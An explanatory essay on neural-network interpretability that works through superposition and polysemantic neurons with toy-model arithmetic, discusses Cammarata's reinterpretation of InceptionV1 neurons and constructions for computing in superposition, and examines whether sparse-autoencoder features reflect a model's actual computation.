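"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" uses "polysemantic" only for neurons that respond to unrelated things. The neuron for a dog's head facing either way doesn't qualify, because both of its cases are dog heads. Calling neuron 4e:55 polysemantic therefore depends on a human judgement that its cases have nothing in common.

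The neuron showed only that one neuron can respond to apparently unrelated things. The evidence about why came from a circuit. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top. In the next layer, it feeds into several neurons that seem mostly to detect dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected another clean car detector.

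The network already had a clean car detector before it mixed the car feature with others, so an inability to tell cars from dogs doesn't explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Mixing would save neurons for more important tasks and do little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has four dog neurons. Each of four breeds activates a different one at strength 1, and a car activates all four at strength 0.5. A neuron in the next layer could add their activations, with a bias of −1. It gets 1 − 1 = 0 from a dog and 2 − 1 = 1 from a car, so it detects cars. Another neuron could read only the first dog neuron, with a bias of −0.5. It gets 0.5 from a dog of the first breed and 0 from a car, so it responds to that breed but not to cars.

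Four neurons now represent five features. This scheme fails when a car and a dog of the first breed appear together, because both of the later neurons then respond twice as strongly as they should.

The scheme also depends on a neuron that recovers the car feature by adding up all four dog neurons. One of the seven arguments for the curve detectors was that later neurons use them in the expected way. Olah and colleagues described how the car feature enters the dog neurons, but they did not identify a neuron that recovers it.

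### A network with known features

Superposition is hard to prove in a network like InceptionV1 because nobody has a list of the network's true features to check against. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by building tiny networks and choosing the features themselves.

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a layer with only m dimensions and then tries to restore them:

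h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, h is the small layer and x′ is the restored list. Each feature has a column in the matrix W, which gives its direction in the small layer. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to write it. The bias b shifts each output up or down.

Training makes the following loss small, added up over all the features and all the training inputs:

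L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ says how much an error in feature i matters.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on the sparsity. If the features are nearly always active, the network gives perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and drops the other three. If the features are rarely active, it keeps all five. When they are also equally important, their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

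### The arithmetic of the pentagon

The five directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose each has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. Each output, before the bias and the ReLU, is then the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and feature 1's:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
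| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The numbers for features 2 to 5 are interference, since those features are absent and should come out as 0. The ReLU removes the two large negative ones, leaving a squared error of 0.31² + 0.31², or about 0.19. A network that stored only two features would make no error on those two and an error of 1 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.6, about three times the pentagon's error.

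Without the ReLU, the two values of −0.81 would stay and the error would be 1.5. Shortening all the directions could reduce the error to 0.6 at best, the same as for storing two features and dropping three. More generally, a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, a result that Elhage and colleagues cite.

A negative bias can remove the positive interference too. Suppose the directions are a little longer, so that every number in the "before" column is multiplied by 1.45, and the bias is −0.45. Feature 1 then comes out as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its two neighbours come out as 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. But weak features come out too weak. At strength 0.5, feature 1 comes out as 0.73 − 0.45 = 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks ended up with a slight negative bias.

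Sparsity matters because the pentagon works badly when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at strength 1, each comes out as 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, so it comes out as 0.62, more than three times as strong as either active feature, even though it is absent. If each feature is active 5% of the time, as in the experiment that gave the regular pentagon, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only about 2% have two or more. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would have two or more.

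Elhage and colleagues found that a network can switch abruptly between ignoring a feature and storing it in superposition with others. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can ignore one feature, or it can point the two in opposite directions, at +1 and −1. With opposite directions, the ReLU removes all the interference when only one feature is active, but when both are active and equally strong, they cancel and the network loses both. As the researchers varied the sparsity and relative importance of the features, the predicted best choice changed suddenly, and trained networks mostly matched it.

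They also trained larger networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself. A feature that overlaps with nothing gets 1. Each feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon gets 1/2.5 = 2/5. In the larger networks, the values clustered at fractions like these, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra, which means that the features had formed small, separate shapes. Elhage and colleagues thought this pattern might be too elegant to hold outside the toy model.

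### What the toy model leaves open

The toy model proves that an ordinary trained network can store more features than it has dimensions. Because the researchers put the features in themselves, superposition is not just one way of describing the result. But Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

One obstacle is that the toy network has to restore every feature on its list, and in the basic experiments the features are independent of each other. A vision network doesn't have to keep every feature, so if it has too few neurons, it can merge sports cars and hatchbacks into a single "car" feature. It loses very little by doing so, because the two look alike and often call for the same response. The basic toy model can't show whether a real network would merge such features or keep them separate, since none of its features are more alike than any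 others.

The small layer h also has no ReLU of its own, so it has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole pentagon would change nothing. That makes h more like a transformer's residual stream than like a layer of InceptionV1, and it means that the basic model says nothing directly about neurons. (Elhage and colleagues also built toy networks that compute with superposed features, which is a harder problem than storing them.)

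### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers often treat polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition. In *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024), Lawrence Chan argued that the two should be distinguished because either can occur without the other. Polysemanticity is an observation about single neurons, whereas superposition is a claim about how many features a whole layer represents.

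Two neurons are enough to get polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose both rest at an activation of 1. A cat raises both by 1, and a car raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 2 | 2 |
| car | 2 | 0 |
| both | 3 | 1 |

Anyone who studied neuron A alone would call it polysemantic, because it responds to both cats and cars. It responds to both because the network stores each feature along a direction that combines neurons A and B, (1, 1) for cats and (1, −1) for cars. These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and half the difference between A and B gives the strength of the car whether or not there is a cat. The network hasn't saved any neurons, since it uses two neurons to represent two features.

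Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons. A residual stream, for example, can carry more features than it has dimensions, but it has no neurons.

At least three things could explain why a neuron responds to both cats and cars. The layer may be in superposition, its features may lie along directions other than those of individual neurons, or researchers may have missed something that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues ruled out the last explanation in 2020.

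### A second look at the cat and the car

Cammarata took up that third explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as a working hypothesis. On his new reading, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. A Chinese press account by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that the neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames, and to the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppress it.

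Cammarata got this result by changing how he examined the neuron. An optimizer that only has to raise an activation will use any details that do so, even in combinations that no photograph contains. ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur easily appear in the optimized images. 高 writes that Cammarata's team adjusted the optimizer to stay close to the patterns of activity that real photographs produce. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation most, so a candidate explanation has to account for both what raises it and what lowers it.

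The foxes and flames are good evidence for the V-shape label, because we wouldn't expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to a jet of water. They don't fully answer the argument from 2020, though. The optimizer drew whiskers only because whiskers raised the activation, even if they do so only in unnatural images. A V is also a common shape, and cat legs, the third item on the original list, fit it less obviously than the other two. Drawings of bare V shapes, like the drawn curves that Olah and colleagues showed to the curve detectors, would test the label more strictly. So would a search for V-shaped objects that don't activate the neuron.

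If the label is correct, circuits through 4e:55 are easier to interpret. Each weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron then means only that a V shape counts as evidence for or against whatever the later neuron detects. The ReLU removes the suppression by round objects before it reaches later neurons, but the suppression is still useful for working out how the network builds 4e:55.

### Does anything read the car back out?

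The car circuit mattered more to the theory. Cammarata writes that he and Olah found it in 2019, that he never saw another like it, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second. He now says they misread it, because "nothing reads that combination" of dog neurons. In the invented example, this means no later neuron adds up the four dog neurons to get the car back.

To find out what the neurons do instead, Cammarata's team had AI agents follow gradients through the circuit, measuring how small changes in one neuron affect later ones, and then cut connections to see what changed. 高 reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on the left and right, whether dogs or cars. They had looked like dog neurons because ImageNet has so many more dogs than cars that the optimizer kept drawing dogs. Their signal then splits, with part going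 to the neurons that classify cars and part to the neurons that classify dogs.

The difference between the two accounts is fairly subtle, since on both of them later car neurons receive input from the neurons in question. On the superposition account, the later neurons recover the car feature from that input by cancelling out the response to dogs. On Cammarata's account, the input carries information about which way an object is facing, and the later neurons combine it with other evidence that the object is a car. The accounts predict different results from ablation. Removing a hidden car feature should make the network worse at recognizing cars from every angle, while removing information about pose should mostly affect cars seen from the front.

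The claim that no later neuron uses the combination is easy to check because InceptionV1 has fixed weights and a limited number of neurons in each later layer. One counterexample would refute it.

### Cleaner late layers

Nearly the whole last layer of InceptionV1 had looked like a jumble, and reinterpreting two examples could not explain why. Cammarata blames mostly the architecture, and says weak tools made the layer look worse. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and he says problems with its design made the later layers "overflow". Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn, which also make those layers easier to interpret.

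DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), another Chinese account, identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, a vision network with residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a change. InceptionV1 has no such connections, so each layer has to pass along everything that later layers will need as well as compute anything new. This may have filled up the late layers.

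Cammarata retrained both designs on the same data at a similar size. He found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the newer design's last layer easy to interpret. He calls this network the first non-trivial one that he feels he mostly understands. The original design still produced messy late layers, so better tools alone don't explain the improvement.

The comparison does not show which change was responsible, because ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in other ways. Residual connections alone are probably not enough. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) describes a neuron that encodes both dogs and mazes, and splits such neurons by finding the separate circuit that is active for each meaning. This method made ResNets, which are built around residual connections, easier to interpret. Dogs and mazes might share a texture or a shape, though, as cats and cars may.

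The figure of 99 to 100% also depends on what counts as interpretable. Even a curve detector looks much less selective for curves when its weak activations are included. Cammarata similarly notes that his estimates of the share of language model neurons that respond to only one kind of thing depend on how far into the weak activations one looks.

### What happens when neurons run short

If networks pack unrelated features together because they lack neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, then smaller networks should have more neurons that respond to unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of the newer design across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A single neuron in the small networks responds to many kinds of car, while the large networks have separate neurons for particular cars. He concludes that a network with too few neurons merges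 related things rather than packing unrelated ones together.

He tried a more extreme version on the layer that contains the curve detectors. 高 and DeepTech深科技 both report that he cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained InceptionV1 from scratch. Because InceptionV1 has no residual connections, information could not bypass the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced the ten detectors for separate orientations, and two others responded to circular shapes.

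This fits Cammarata's view, but it is a weaker test of superposition than it looks. The toy network superposes features only when they are sparse, and when they are dense it keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. Curves and edges appear in almost every photograph, so features at this depth are probably less sparse than features for particular cars or breeds of dog. The theory of superposition therefore doesn't clearly predict that neurons here would respond to unrelated features. The 300-fold comparison is a better test because it includes late layers, where features should be rarer.

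Examining neurons one at a time can also miss some of what a layer represents. Gorton found curve features in InceptionV1 that exist only as combinations of neurons. Ten neurons with clear labels might together represent finer distinctions than those labels describe. Cammarata distrusts evidence from sparse autoencoders, partly because he found, according to 高, that their features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons.

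### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to odd collections of things, especially in the original InceptionV1. Cammarata explains most of them by a motif he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. Things several steps apart may have nothing in common.

In 高's example, a neuron that responds to the yellow flowers of oilseed rape might also come to respond to other yellow things and to round things. It might also come to respond to animals that stand in fields of flowers, then to dogs, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers, the dogs and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata gives an example from a language model, where a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't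 contain those letters.

The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper he worked on, before he had watched neurons develop over training. He has since followed the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find in a retrained version of the original InceptionV1, and reports that they grew to respond to things reasonably close to what they already responded to.

This idea can be tested by looking at the order in which a neuron acquired its responses. Looking only at the final set isn't enough, because a person with enough imagination can link almost any two things in a few steps. If Cammarata is right, a new response should usually be closely related to one the neuron already has. If unrelated features were being packed together, a new response would often have no connection to the existing ones. In a blind test, judges could see a neuron's existing responses next to a new one, either its real next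 response or one borrowed from another neuron, and rate how closely they are related. If the judges couldn't tell the real responses from the borrowed ones, that would suggest observers had read the orderly growth into the neuron's history.

Even if recursive generalization explains why a neuron responds to rape flowers, dogs and broccoli, the neuron passes the same signal to the next layer for all three. Someone reading a circuit would still need to know which of them a particular weight is for. But the branches would be related and traceable, so the neuron's grouping would contain information about how the network represents the world, whereas under superposition the grouping would be close to arbitrary.

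### How much of the case for superposition remains

The car circuit is now much weaker evidence for superposition. It was a single case, its discoverers never identified a neuron that read the car feature, and one of them now says there isn't one. Neuron 4e:55 is also a much weaker example than it was, although the V shape needs stricter tests. These problems, and the fact that the newer design's last layer is easy to interpret, make it doubtful that superposition explains why neurons in InceptionV1 respond to unrelated things. Some researchers think even that conclusion goes too far. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

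The mathematics of the toy model, including the cosines, doesn't depend on what neuron 4e:55 detects, and trained networks do arrange sparse features in pentagons. Cammarata's results are evidence about how often real networks meet the conditions for this arrangement, which he has tested most thoroughly in vision networks.

Residual connections could move superposition out of the neurons and into the residual stream, which many layers write to. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, the stream may still have to carry more features than it has dimensions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this division in transformers that are close to full capacity, arguing that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. On that view, Cammarata could be right about neurons,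 but understanding a circuit would still require separating the features in the stream that connects them.

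## How can a network compute with more features than neurons?

The toy network with the pentagon only stores and reconstructs features. A circuit has to compute new features from old ones, and interference at one step becomes an error in the input to the next. Most of the theory deals with binary features, which are either absent (0) or present (1), and a single operation, AND.

One neuron can compute the AND of two binary features a and b:

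ReLU(a + b − 1)

When both features are present, the neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When only one is present, the total is 0, and when neither is, the total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A layer that computes the AND of every pair of m features this way needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for 100 features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few features are present at once.

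### Twenty-eight ANDs from fourteen neurons

In this construction, each neuron reads many features and keeps the bias of −1. It fires whenever at least two of its features are present, but its output doesn't show which ones. A later layer checks for a particular pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both features.

Here is a small case. Call eight features A to H, and let each of fourteen neurons read four of them:

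ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG, BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH, EFGH

Every pair of features appears together in exactly three neurons, and every trio in exactly one. If only A and B are present, ABCD, ABEF and ABGH output 1, and the other eleven neurons output 0. The reading for "A and B" is the average output of those three neurons, which is 1. The reading for "A and C" is the average output of ABCD, ACEG and ACFH, which is 1/3 because A and B together activate ABCD. The reading for "C and E" is 0. Any cutoff between 1/3 and 1 gives the right answer for all 28 pairs.

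The readings get worse as more features are present:

| Features present | Reading if both members of the pair are present | Reading if only one is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1 |

When A, B, C and D are all present, the three neurons that read both A and E each output 1, because each also reads B, C or D. The reading for "A and E" is therefore 1 even though E is absent. The reading is also 1 when only A and E are present, so no single cutoff works both when two features are present and when four are.

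### How many neurons it takes

Hänni and colleagues connect features to neurons at random. Each feature feeds into each neuron with a small probability, so any two features share some neurons by chance, and a third feature feeds into only a few of those. The error in the average shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons, so halving the error takes four times as many neurons. If the number of features present at once and the tolerated error stay fixed, the number of neurons needed to compute all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs grows only as a power of log m.

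That result assumes each feature arrives on its own input line. For inputs that are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues' single-layer theorem requires about √m neurons, ignoring logarithms. Their deep networks need m^(2/3), the larger figure given in the abstract. Errors could grow exponentially in a deep network, so they put an error-correcting layer between every two computing layers, which doubles the depth.

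These counts exclude the weights that read out the answers. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task in a toy model, notes that the readout makes the network effectively two layers deep. With 100 features, there are 4,950 possible readouts, each with its own weights.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies a stricter task. The network receives its inputs in superposition, computes a chosen list of m′ ANDs, and outputs the results in superposition, in a fixed order, for the next layer to use. The paper proves that this takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons.

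The proof works by counting how many different sets of weights a task requires. A simpler task is to put ten features into any requested order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least 22 bits of information. For twenty features the minimum is 62 bits. For m′ features the weights need about m′ log m′ bits, and a layer with n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 1,000 neurons that is around 100,000, ignoring constants. This limit doesn't apply to storing features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

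The bound doesn't depend on the activation function, and it still holds if the network gets some inputs wrong. It also doesn't contradict Hänni and colleagues. Computing every possible AND is always the same task, so the information about which pairs somebody chose is stored in the readout and doesn't have to be in the weights that compute the ANDs.

Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′ log m′ neurons and no errors. For most features, it gives each output its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. Each input to an AND adds 1 to every neuron in the set when present, and the bias subtracts 1, so the set is active only if both inputs are present. The overlap between sets causes some stray activity. The network dilutes this activity by averaging over each set, then writes the result into a new set and turns anything below one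 half into zero. This works well when each input feeds few outputs. For an input that feeds many, they use something closer to Hänni and colleagues' method, which gives each input its own set and reads the AND from the neurons that two sets share.

These results require features to be binary and very few of them to be present at once. The main proof allows two at a time, and the resources required grow exponentially with the number allowed.

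### Packing whole circuits into one network

An AND is a very small circuit. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) asked how many small networks fit into a large one, and concluded that this depends on the small networks' total number of parameters rather than their number of neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong because the noise in their construction grew too fast from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, co-written by Linsefors, fixed the construction and kept the main conclusion.

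Suppose a large network with D neurons per layer has to run T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, where D is less than Td. At most z circuits are active on any input. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several network neurons, so that any two neurons from different circuits share at most one network neuron. Averaging the copies recovers the circuit neuron's activation, and any one neuron from another circuit can disturb only one copy.

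The noise reaches the active circuits in two steps. In layer 1, an active circuit's signal spills into neurons that it shares with inactive circuits. In layer 2, the inactive circuits' weights act on that spill and carry it into neurons that the active circuits use. An inactive circuit has activations of zero, but its weights are still there. From layer 2 onwards, the typical error in an active circuit at layer l is roughly

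√((l − 1) z T d² / D²)

T in the formula is the total number of circuits, not just the few that are active. Even the worst errors stay small only if T is at most about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Experiments on networks with a single computing layer will miss most of this noise.

The construction also relies on the ReLU to block noise. As long as the errors are small, neurons that belong only to inactive circuits stay below zero and pass nothing on. Without such suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits are in superposition.

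*Rotations in superposition* reports a test with handwritten weights. Each circuit had four neurons per layer and rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer, provided a switch was set to 1. The switch needs some protection of its own. If one neuron copied it as ReLU(2s − 1), a slightly low value of 0.9 would become 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2, then 0. The researchers used two neurons instead:

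ReLU(2s − 0.5) − ReLU(2s − 1.5)

This gives exactly 0 for any s below 0.25 and exactly 1 for any s above 0.75.

Researchers packed 557 circuits into a network 1,000 neurons wide, so the circuits' 2,228 small neurons shared 1,000 large ones. With one circuit active at a time, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first four of five rotations, but all 557 did so only for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed to do so on the first rotation. Once the noise on a switch passed 0.25, inactive circuits began to turn on and add noise, which turned on others in a chain reaction the researchers call a seizure.

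For one active circuit, D²/d² is 62,500, so 557 is less than a hundredth of what the formula gives without its constants and logarithms. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers says the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At this width, the limit is 250 circuits, which have 1,000 neurons in total, the same number as the network, so there would be no superposition. If the same threshold held at a width of 10,000, the limit would be 25,000 circuits, with ten circuit neurons for every neuron in the network.

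Other constructions might do better. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes one that has no noise but allows only one circuit to be active at a time.

### What training produces

A network can have the capacity for superposition without learning to use it. One experiment tested this with a task small enough to examine neuron by neuron. The network receives a first name and a last name, and has to output whether the pair names one of eight famous athletes. Every first and last name has its own input.

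The researchers first solved the task by hand with six neurons. Each neuron reads the first and last names of four athletes, with a bias of −1, and each athlete has a different set of three neurons. "Peyton Manning" fires all three of his neurons. "Peyton Ruth", who doesn't exist, fires only the two that Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share. The output counts the firing neurons and accepts the name if the count is above 2.5. These sets of three are small output channels. The number of neurons grows slowly with the number of athletes, and 64 athletes need only 12 neurons.

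They then trained a network of the same size. A couple of its neurons worked roughly as in the handwritten version, but others had formed pairs that did something the researchers hadn't expected. Each first name had a score, and the matching last name had the opposite score:

| Name | Sum of scores | ReLU(sum) | ReLU(−sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1 − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Peyton Manning | 2 − 2 | 0 | 0 |
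| Peyton Ruth | 2 − 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Babe Manning | 1 − 2 | 0 | 1 |

Activity in either neuron counts against the name. Two neurons can store any number of athletes this way, provided no two share a name, and trained networks with only two neurons could learn the method. So a network that stores more facts than it has neurons isn't necessarily using superposition. But storing more athletes requires scores that are larger or closer together, and the output doesn't identify the athlete, so a later layer can't use it to look up the athlete's sport.

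Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found evidence for output channels in small trained networks, reported in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They sorted the networks' weights by sign and looked for feature channels, which are combinations of neurons that serve the same feature. Channels share neurons, so each neuron looks polysemantic, but the pattern of signs let them work out the whole computation in several networks. Ordinary training had produced the same technique that Adler and Shavit had designed on paper. All of these networks compute Boolean functions (functions of true-or-false inputs), where clean codes are easier to recognize than in a language model.

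Noise seems to affect which solution a network learns. In early experiments described in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors trained toy networks with one computing layer, and their circuits spread over many neurons. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate those of a later layer, each circuit used only a few neurons, as the construction requires. She calls the evidence weak, partly because the training loss rewarded merging circuits more than separating them.

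### Does noise keep superposition out of the neurons?

Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because of noise and partly because the drawbacks of correcting the errors probably outweigh the benefits. She also cites a parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces. In that decomposition, the MLP layers had fewer active pieces than neurons. In *Rotations in superposition*, Bushnaq describes similar early results for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose layers rarely seemed to have more of these pieces than neurons.

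The theorems allow superposition in the neurons, since Adler and Shavit's network has it in every layer and makes no errors. But they support the claim that it takes a lot of extra computation. Adler and Shavit's network uses extra layers for cleanup, and Hänni and colleagues' deep construction uses half its layers for error correction.

The gain also depends on the number of active circuits, z. If T can be as large as D²/(z²d²), there can be D/(z²d) small neurons per large neuron. In a layer of 3,000 neurons with circuits of width 4, that is 30 small neurons per large one when 5 circuits are active. With 20 active the figure is about 2, and with 30 it falls below 1, so giving every circuit its own neurons would be better. A network that only needs small errors on average can have more active circuits, because z then replaces z² in the formula. About 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active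 at a time, far more than in the packed construction. This doesn't rule out similar packing in GPT-2, because a network can also block noise with pairs of active neurons whose changes cancel.

The residual stream avoids much of this problem because it mainly carries features between layers, and the ReLUs of the neurons that read from it can remove small interference.

Facts are the hardest case for Linsefors. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct, without any training, the weights of an MLP layer that stores F facts in about F log F parameters, the best possible rate. They cite earlier measurements that put language models near the same rate. A layer with n² weights could then hold far more facts than it has neurons. *Rotations in superposition* suggests that many of these facts may not be independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of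 France is Paris" have the same answer, so they could share neurons that handle all facts ending in "Paris". Sharing neurons helps only where facts overlap, and the researchers say they don't yet know how models memorize so much.

A lookup can also happen in a single layer, before the worst noise appears. Linsefors's argument is therefore strongest when many multi-step circuits are active at once, and weaker for simple recall. Real models may also correct errors. As weak evidence for this, Hänni and colleagues cite work by Heimersheim and Mendel in which small changes to GPT-2 Small's activations hardly affected its output.

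### When a feature is clean enough to use

One part of a network can pass a feature to another only if the first part writes it along some direction and the second reads it with an error small enough for the computation that follows. Researchers often use a weaker standard, counting a feature as represented if some cutoff separates the inputs that have it from those that don't. Hänni and colleagues show that meeting this weaker standard isn't enough for computation.

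Suppose two features each give readings between 0 and 0.49 when absent and between 0.51 and 1 when present. A cutoff of 0.5 detects both perfectly. But if both features are present with readings of 0.51, the AND neuron outputs 0.51 + 0.51 − 1 = 0.02. If one is present with a reading of 1 and the other is absent with a reading of 0.49, it outputs 1 + 0.49 − 1 = 0.49. The neuron can therefore output more when only one feature is present than when both are.

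Hänni and colleagues instead require every reading to be within ε of the true 0 or 1, on every input. The AND neuron then outputs at least 1 − 2ε when both features are present and at most 2ε otherwise, so the two ranges don't overlap if ε is below 1/4. But each AND can double the error. An error of 0.05 can become 0.1 after one AND, 0.2 after two and 0.4 after three, which is above the 1/4 limit, so a fourth AND may not distinguish the two cases.

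A feature can also meet this standard without any part of the network using it. Suppose four neurons have no bias, and their weights from features a and b are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If both features are present, the outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0. If only a is present, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and if only b is present, they are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Adding the first and last outputs, subtracting the middle two and halving the result gives exactly a AND b, although nobody chose the weights to compute it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer of random weights approximately does the same for every pair of features. They therefore warn that finding a feature in a network's activations, even with a sparse autoencoder, is weak evidence that the network uses it.

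## When does a feature found in activations belong to the computation?

An SAE learns from activations, which depend on the data as well as on the network, so a pattern in them may come from the photographs or text that researchers happened to use. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which help describe a layer's statistics, from features of the model, which the network's computations use. They argue that any method that decomposes a layer in isolation will tend to find features of the activations.

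In one example, a network takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but every input in the dataset happens to lie on a complicated curve. The curve shows up in the activations, so someone who studies them might think the network uses it in its computation.

### The red square

Suppose a layer has two neurons. One has an activation of 1 when the picture shows something red, and the other when it shows something square. In the next layer, neuron R takes input only from the red neuron and neuron S only from the square neuron, both with a weight of 1. In the dataset, 60% of the pictures show a red square, 10% a red circle, 10% a blue square and 20% a blue circle.

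An SAE could use the directions (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "square". A red square then has an L1 penalty of 2, and the average penalty over the dataset is 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.4. If the dictionary also has the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), a single feature at strength 1.41 can represent a red square, and the average falls to 0.6 × 1.41 + 0.2 = 1.05. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours a "red square" feature, and the "red" feature then fires only for red circles.

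The formula for edge weights gives this circuit:

| | to R | to S |
|---|---|---|
| from "red" | 1 | 0 |
| from "square" | 0 | 1 |
| from "red square" | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The outputs are still right, since 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1. But the circuit has four edges instead of two, and one of its nodes is a combination that the next layer never uses as a unit.

Now replace R and S with a single neuron that takes colour and shape as inputs, each with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1. It fires only for red squares, so "red square" is a good description of what it detects. The activations of the earlier layer haven't changed, so the SAE will learn the same dictionary as before. Those activations don't show whether the next layer uses colour and shape separately or together.

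Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar example and doubt that adjusting the sparsity penalty would help, though they don't claim that SAEs always learn combinations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, consider three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can hold each colour and each shape separately, while one with nine can hold every combination and needs only one active feature per picture. The size of the dictionary can therefore determine which features the SAE learns, even though the network stays the same.

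*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learned pairs of features instead of the individual ones. Readers pointed out, and Anders accepted, that the pairs were the main directions in which the data varied and that a different choice of features could have produced the same data. The experiment illustrates this ambiguity, but it is weak evidence that SAEs work badly, because the data didn't determine which features the researchers had in mind.

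### Leftovers from a computation

Some structure in a layer exists only because the network needs several neurons to compute one thing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe ten neurons that together approximate x². The next layer reads only the combination of their activations that gives x², so nine other independent directions in the layer don't affect it.

The absolute value of x gives a smaller example:

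|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron fires when x is positive and another when x is negative. They never fire together, so an SAE will probably return them as two features, "x is positive" and "x is negative". Both labels are accurate and easy to understand, but the next layer receives only the sum of the two neurons' activations, so the sign of x has no effect on anything later.

This would be easy to spot from the outgoing weights of two neurons, but much harder to spot in a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions in superposition, where the neurons for different functions overlap. An SAE might return many directions that seem to make sense but interact with the next layer in very complicated ways.

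### Can interventions settle the question?

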